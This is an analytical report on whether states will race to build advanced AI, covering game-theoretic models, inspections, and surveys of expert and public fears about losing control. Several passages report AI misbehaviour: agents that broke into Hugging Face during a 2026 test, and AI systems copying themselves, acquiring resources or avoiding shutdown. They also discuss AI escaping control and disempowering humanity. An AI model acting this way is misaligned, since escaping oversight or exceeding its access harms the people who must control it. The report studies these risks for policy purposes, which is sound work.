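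Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each also knows its rival's. Openness makes states that are far apart compete less, because the leader can be safe without much risk of losing and the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners. But it leads states that are level to cut corners to get ahead. In the main example, with intense rivals, the first effect is stronger as long as decisiveness is below 6, so openness makes the race safer, while secrecy is safer above 6.

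The switch happens because a weak state rarely beats a strong one when performance almost entirely decides who wins. A secret race is then dangerous mainly when both states happen to be weak, since a state that knows it is weak takes more risks. An open race is dangerous whenever the two are close in strength, even if both are strong, and this is more common than both being weak.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb and was putting speed first. This implies that states should be open about their capabilities early and more guarded near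 the end. That advice is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which stage AI has reached. Companies that promise rapid and certain progress may encourage governments to believe that small leads are decisive, and so to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out agreements, which could change these results.

### A trust dilemma, if both sides see it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. They reason from two assumptions that advocates of racing already make, without trying to prove that ASI is dangerous. One is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are well informed and put their own survival first.

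On those assumptions, a rival would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An ASI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even if control held, the few people controlling the ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Well-informed states would recognise these dangers and prefer to hold back together.

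Beliefs about a rival can decide whether a state races. In one of their examples, American leaders think that building ASI carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad. So they build it. If they had put the chance of China building it at 5%, they would have held back, even with the same view of the danger.

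Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state needs only moderate trust in its rival to justify holding back, and that inspections can be far from perfect. In their sample payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

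Arguments for racing also depend on the assumption that states are well informed, so it is fair to use that assumption against them. But it doesn't follow that real governments are in a trust dilemma. A government confident that it could control ASI may prefer to race alone, and its rival has to respond to that however much the rival knows. Katzke and Futerman also say that a state bent on survival treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome, yet their sample payoffs put it only one point below racing together. If it were worth −10, the state would need to be 58% confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 11%. They could reply that racing together might end in war or loss of control, so its value should fall as well. The amount of trust a state needs therefore depends on whether its leaders are more afraid of being left behind or of racing together.

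### Whether restraint spreads

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. They lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival could steal the technology or sabotage the project. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and being left behind is still worth 0. They point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it still ties with restraint if the rival holds back and does better if the rival races, so with these payoffs alone, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

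Their case for restraint therefore depends on their next claim, that a state's choice affects its rival's. If Washington races, Beijing may conclude that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. If Washington holds back, it can offer to cooperate or threaten to sabotage a rival's project. They are unsure whether such threats would make things better or worse. Suppose that a rival facing a racer has a 20% chance of holding back. With the payoffs above, restraint is the better choice only if it raises that chance above 47%. Cooperation could also bring its own benefits, which would lower this threshold.

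Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the main objection to their own argument. If the rival is going to race anyway, joining in adds little to the danger and makes domination by the rival less likely. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is. But the objection doesn't require certainty. A rival may decide mostly on other grounds, such as profit or domestic politics. Restraint might then change its chance of holding back by only five percentage points when 27 are needed. Nobody has measured this effect. A state that is behind might treat a leader's pause as an opportunity, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

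### The security dilemma and the missile gap

Political scientists were studying how states misjudge their rivals long before AI. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer make its rivals less safe. The rivals respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how leaders make this worse. They know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, they see no innocent reason for it and conclude that the rival is aggressive. They also interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, and tend to mistake a rival's uncoordinated actions for a deliberate plan.

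Jervis thought that some hostility was real and not a misunderstanding. Concessions calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one, so a state needs to know which kind it faces before it can tell whether restraint is wise. Advocates and opponents of an AI pause often disagree about which kind of rival their own state faces.

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 shows what can happen when a state misjudges its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues collect, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

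Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built up its missiles because it thought it was behind and couldn't see what the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev had hoped to convince the Americans that they could not catch up, but he spurred them to build faster. Their account explains how the build-up began, but not why more than nine tenths of those missiles came after 1961, when Washington knew it was ahead. By then the programme probably had supporters in the armed forces, industry and Congress who would have wanted it whatever the Soviet Union had.

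The atomic bomb followed a similar course. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists on the Manhattan Project later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project rush. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In both cases, correcting the belief did not stop the programme. If Americans are wrong to think that China is racing to superintelligence, it may matter a great deal whether they find out before or after building a programme to beat it.

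### Is China racing?

Whether China races to build advanced AI depends partly on what its leaders expect the technology to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects that whichever state builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first will dominate all the others. The second expects ASI to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The third expects AI to take over much of human work but not to overturn the balance of power. A government that holds the third view has little reason to race for ASI, though it may want to use AI throughout its industry.

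China's published policy suggests a government of this kind. Its "AI Plus" initiative, announced in August 2025, is meant to spread AI through industry and daily life. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke observes that the document never mentions AGI. Chinese companies also mostly have priorities other than AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions. By contrast, the four largest American data-centre companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Rendall and colleagues write that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

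Other explanations fit much of this evidence. Gong himself adds that leaving AGI out of the document doesn't mean the government fails to understand its importance. A plan for using AI in factories would be unlikely to announce a superintelligence project. American export controls also limit China's supply of advanced chips, and it would be hard to tell a state that couldn't get enough chips to race from one that didn't want to race.

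Wide use is also an ambitious aim. An essay in American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for leadership in AI "beyond dispute" and warns Americans not to assume that China is settling for less than the frontier. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but thinks it matters more whether either can spread AI successfully. In *China's next five-year bet*, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, doubts that China's push will succeed, noting that local governments are short of cash and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

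The public record suggests that the Chinese state mainly wants AI to be widely used, while a few companies aim to build AGI. It is weaker evidence of what China would do later. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer writes that China emerged as a frontier AI power in 2025, with models that compete with leading American ones. The AI Plus document will therefore do little to reassure an American planner who worries about what China could do as well as what it intends.

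If China is holding back, fear need not be the reason. Suppose that both countries put *C* at 1, but the United States thinks the winner takes everything while China puts the winner's advantage, *W*, at only 0.2. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the United States races. China would much rather pause than race if the United States paused, and it gains almost nothing by racing if the United States races. But if Americans convince China that the winner takes everything, China will race too, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

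Beijing can find plenty of support for that conclusion in what Americans have written. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such proposals give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry.

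Washington has tended to overestimate China's progress in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have exaggerated it. When DeepSeek did produce an impressive model, several analysts argued that the United States should respond with measures such as export controls instead of speeding up its own work. They meant these measures as an alternative to racing, but, as in other security dilemmas, Beijing could easily see them as an attempt to hold China back.

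### What inspections and signals can change

Inspections can change a state's estimate of what its rival is doing, but they don't change the payoffs. Suppose that A, with a *C* of 3, thinks there is a 30% chance that B is pausing. A needs at least 48% to pause, so it races. Suppose also that inspectors would catch a racing state 70% of the time and never accuse an innocent one. If they visit B and find nothing, A should raise its estimate to 59%, which is enough for it to pause, even though the inspectors miss almost a third of cheats. If A had put *C* at 2, it would have needed 79% and would still have raced after the same clean report.

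States may still refuse inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose military secrets as well. Some agreements have found a way around this. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over each other's territory to take pictures, but the country below could first check that the aircraft was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

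Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to be easier to monitor than most military technology. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. But companies also build enormous data centres for commercial AI, so observers can learn little about a data centre's purpose from seeing it. Katzke and Futerman also concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread the training of an ASI over many sites or use far fewer chips.

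A state can also try to show its intentions through its actions. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, as a sign that a state wants to avoid a race. In the early 1960s the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but it was building up its missile force at the same time. A state that is racing also wants its rival to keep control of its AI, so it has the same reason to share the research. Sharing is therefore weak evidence of restraint, though it can make both sides safer and may persuade the rival's scientists that the danger is real. A state would give better evidence by doing something it could not do while racing, such as limiting its largest data centres and letting inspectors count the chips.

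Governments also have to choose what to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some safety research makes AI more capable, and that joint work can expose secrets or let a rival plant a hidden weakness. They consider verification methods one of the more suitable areas for rivals to research together. Such research could help worried states recognise each other, but it would do much less about a rival that isn't worried. Inspectors sent to State B, with its *C* of 1, would correctly report that B was racing, and State A would have even less reason to pause. A joint pause would become possible only if B's leaders came to think that losing control was more likely, or worse, than they had supposed.

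## What AI experts believe about loss of control, and how it has moved

Few heads of government can judge whether artificial superintelligence would stay under control. They depend on advisers, who depend on the people who build and study AI. If fear of losing control is growing, it should be visible among these experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest record of their views, a series of surveys that includes the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

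### Four surveys

The group emails researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and keeps most of its questions nearly identical from one survey to the next. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and on six conferences and journals in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the group did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, describes them in detail.

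| Fielded | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcome | Date by which human-level AI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| **2022** | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| **2023** | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| **December 2024** | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

"Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than AGI. In the last three rows, the worst outcome is that advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and serious disempowerment of humanity. The 2016 figure comes from a different question, which asked for the chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer to that question was also 5% in 2022 and 2023.

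### Dates moved more than danger

Researchers' estimates of the danger rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, and show no clear trend before that. Their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed much more, and are now 19 years earlier than in 2016. Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

The median estimate of danger doubled in the last survey, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 54 out of 100 researchers say 5% or less and the other 46 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If five researchers move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 95 have not changed their answers and the mean has risen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

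In 2023, between 41% and 51% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded. In 2024 the figure was 51% for all the wordings combined, so it rose by at most about ten percentage points and possibly by much less. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The survey team widened its sample between those two years, so the drop may not reflect a change of mind either.

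Comparing answers to different questions can make the rise look bigger. VentureBeat reported that in 2023, 10% of researchers put at least a 25% chance on outcomes in the range of human extinction. Portfolio gives a figure of 26% for 2024. The 2023 figure probably comes from the "extremely bad" question, while the 2024 figure pools the questions about extinction and disempowerment.

Many respondents don't seem to have treated a date 15 years earlier as a reason to worry more, even though it would leave less time to learn how to control the technology. They may think the danger depends on how people build AI rather than when, or they may never have compared their two answers.

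A poll from before the series began also suggests that the average has moved little. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effect of human-level AI. The experts gave existential catastrophe a mean chance of 18%, almost the same as the AI Impacts figure for 2024. However, some respondents came from conferences on AGI, where people already took the idea seriously, and the most-cited AI researchers in the poll gave 8%.

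### What the question asks

In 2023 the survey team gave different researchers different versions of the question about extinction and disempowerment.

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Future AI advances** | 5% | 16.2% |
| **Future AI advances, within 100 years** | 5% | 14.4% |
| **Human inability to control advanced AI** | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent as a group, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual was being inconsistent. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The effect is as large as the apparent change over time. In 2023, researchers asked about control typically answered 10%, the same as researchers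 asked the general question a year later.

All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why extinction is much harder to bring about. People live all over the world, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill every survivor. A researcher who answers 10% might therefore put 1% on extinction and 9% on people permanently losing power to AI. Newspapers tend to report such an answer as a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. For a government deciding whether to race, the distinction matters less than it might seem, because permanent disempowerment would also cancel the benefits of winning.

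The "extremely bad" question instead asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. This reminds them that things could go well, which may be why fewer give 10% or more to the worst outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the team for asking directly about extinction, on the grounds that the framing promotes the idea. The gap between the two formats gives this criticism some support, but the gap is modest, and 38% of researchers still gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome.

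The wording of the question also affects the dates. When researchers were asked in 2024 when AI could take over all human occupations, they gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for all tasks. The team that ran the survey doesn't know why the difference is so large.

### Who answers, and which average

About nine in ten of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not reply. If they were only half as likely as respondents to put the danger at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 28%, not 51%. In 2023 the team found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about the mix of people in the sample. But this doesn't show that worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to reply, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't.

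The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These people might expect powerful AI sooner but also expect it to turn out well. According to the survey paper, staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample comes.

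Some groups are much more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to attend talks about it or work on preventing it. This doesn't make them wrong, and they have usually thought about the question for longer, but their answers don't represent the whole field.

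Even within one sample, "what experts believe" depends on which average is used. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of which ran from 0% to 70%. When answers are this spread out, a few high ones pull the mean far above the median. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%, with 14 points coming from the last researcher. The median describes the typical researcher, but a leader who thinks any of the five might be right, and can't tell which, should believe something closer to the mean.

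Choosing between the median and the mean matters in the race model of Roussel and colleagues. Suppose a leader uses the survey figure as her estimate of the chance that a state which races and wins will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and the speed gained by racing is fixed. If she uses the medians, her threshold for joining a pause drops from 6.8 in 2023 to 2.9 in 2024, a big move towards restraint. It drops only from 1.4 to 1.1 if she uses the means, so she was already fairly willing to pause and has hardly changed.

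These averages also combine researchers from many countries, so they cannot show whether the experts who advise Beijing are as worried as those who advise Washington.

### Months of argument

If experts disagree because some haven't heard the best arguments, discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The tournament included 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

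The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates. Individual estimates of extinction also varied widely within the groups, from next to nothing to 37%, even without the most extreme answers at each end.

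It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events such as elections and wars months or a few years ahead. Experts know more about AI, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that they have no track record of predicting AGI either. They may also have chosen their field because they were already worried.

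In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading, discussing and questioning each other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, against 40% for the worried group. The two groups mainly disagreed about how quickly things could go wrong and how strong the evidence must be to justify expecting something unprecedented.

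The institute also looked for findings that would change people's minds by 2030. The most promising was a test showing that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' estimates implied that even settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, neither more reports and briefings nor a single piece of evidence will do much to unite expert opinion.

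The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that forecasters disagreed about how Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model would affect government restrictions on dangerous models. Some took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that restrictions would soon follow. Others thought governments would do less because the company had already restrained itself.

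In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. In an article with a Greek version on Insider.gr, *Bloomberg* calls the institute's polling the best attempt it knows of to answer such questions. Its answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", but it finds the odds worryingly high.

The institute has also had trouble with wording. In an earlier round, it asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the description after a critic pointed out the difference.

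### Why sceptics are sceptical

Some sceptics doubt that AI would want to take control. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that the desire to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. He thinks engineers will choose AI systems' goals and build in limits on how the systems pursue them. Those who disagree answer that a system could seek control without any desire to dominate, because being shut down or running short of resources would get in the way of almost any goal.

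In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and slower still to trust it with anything important. That would leave time to find and fix faults, as people did with electricity and aircraft. Their argument is persuasive about passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions. It is weaker against an AI system that escapes before anyone has adopted it, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

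Others, including the critics in Scientific American, object that attention to catastrophe distracts from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is real. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. When the AI Impacts team asked about the next thirty years, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. People can worry about an issue without making it their top priority, and governments' advisers mostly work on top priorities.

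It is hard to tell from these surveys whether individual sceptics have changed their minds since 2024, because the surveys don't follow the same people from year to year. An exception is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which in 2019 resurveyed some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. By then they expected many AI advances sooner and were still mostly optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but that was before ChatGPT and well before the incidents of 2026.

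### After the summer of 2026

In September 2026, several prominent researchers publicly gave alarming estimates of the risk from AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

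Hubinger's figure is far more alarming than the similar survey median of 10%, because he was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey sets no deadline and also counts disempowerment. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, unless developers introduce more safeguards. That estimate covers much smaller disasters, since "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone.

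Experts who speak out have not always changed their minds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), but he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. He now seems to think it could happen sooner. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, said in late 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adds that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

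The people who speak out are also a selected group. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are overrepresented, and that Palisade says the sample is not representative. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that an absurdly high number. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but not that most of their colleagues are.

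The AI Impacts figures stop in December 2024, so they can't show whether the typical researcher has followed. A small Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, taken in the first nine days of October 2026, after the summer's incidents, gives some indication. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

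Someone who sees a 2% chance might well choose "plausible". Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, the 30% could be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Almost four in ten respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, by contrast, 34% preferred slower global progress over the next five years and another 34% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted towards caution since then, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

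Officials may ask a chatbot for a quick summary of expert opinion. In November 2026 Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including the surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. An official who consulted several models would get similar numbers and could easily conclude that the experts agree.

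## What the public believes about loss of control, and how it has moved

Elected leaders need voters' support, so if enough voters feared losing control of AI, a president might slow its development even if his advisers thought the danger was small. In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate a probability, while members of the public more often say how worried they are, which is easier to answer but harder to interpret. Most of the polling on loss of control comes from the United States.

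### How the question changes the answer

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that fear rose by 12 points. Polls taken within a few months of each other in 2026 differ by far more than 12 points.

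The magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politico asked respondents how great the risk was (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*), as did pollsters for ABC News and the Washington Post (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The table paraphrases the questions.

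| Poll (all 2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **The Argument**, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| **ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos**, October | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% said high |
| **Politico/Public First**, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 37% said significant or almost certain, and another 26% said moderate |
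| **Quinnipiac**, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |

All four results could describe the same public. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity could say that she is concerned and that the risk is moderate, but that extinction isn't likely. Quinnipiac's question is also the easiest to agree with, because respondents only have to think AI could "potentially threaten" survival. And polls about concern don't separate likelihood from severity. One person may be very concerned because she thinks extinction is coming, and another only because it would be so terrible.

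In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". The typical AI researcher is far less alarmed. Some of the 17% may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, since poll respondents face no consequences for exaggerating. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its headline overstates the result, because the majority includes the 26% who called the risk only moderate.

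Extinction is also only one possible result of losing control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is closer to active loss of control. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which resembles passive loss of control. Just over half as many saw a high risk of extinction, so many of those who fear dependence on AI don't expect it to kill everyone.

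### The same question over time

Tracking changes in opinion requires asking the same question repeatedly, but the research website Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

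On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a YouGov (2023) poll of 1,989 adults that November, and 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. The second drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Public concern therefore fell while AI was becoming much more capable and researchers were, if anything, slightly more worried.

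The first reading might have been too high because the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI. YouGov tested this later in April 2023 with a modified version and got much the same result. AI was also unusually prominent in the news that spring, only months after ChatGPT was released, and people may have stopped thinking about extinction once the novelty wore off.

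Concern then started to rise again. YouGov found it higher in mid-2025 than in March of that year. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it had reached 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates were much less worried than either group, the national figure was well above the 36% of late 2024 and had probably passed its 2023 level too.

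The Pew Research Center asks Americans a broader question, about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. Fear of extinction fell during that time while general unease did not, so neither can be used to measure the other.

Pollsters asked two other questions both before and after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. These figures had hardly changed since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began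 in March. If the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance.

The summer's events therefore didn't turn the public against AI in general, but they may have made people more afraid of losing control of it. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals could read about the break-in and become more worried about superintelligence without changing her mind about the chatbot. YouGov's question about the human race is better suited to detecting that kind of change, but its readings of mid-2025 and September 2026 are more than a year apart, so any difference between them could have many other causes.

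### A fear that became partisan

In 2023, YouGov found that liberals and conservatives worried about AI ending humanity at similar rates, 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives.

Other polls show a similar gap between the parties. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

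The people whose votes President Trump depends on most are the least worried about AI. Even so, in Politico's poll, 60% of those who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris. Trump voters favoured pausing development over continuing it by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters by 58% to 28%. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some of his supporters may have followed his lead, or people who dislike him may have turned against a technology he promotes.

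Younger people are more negative about AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

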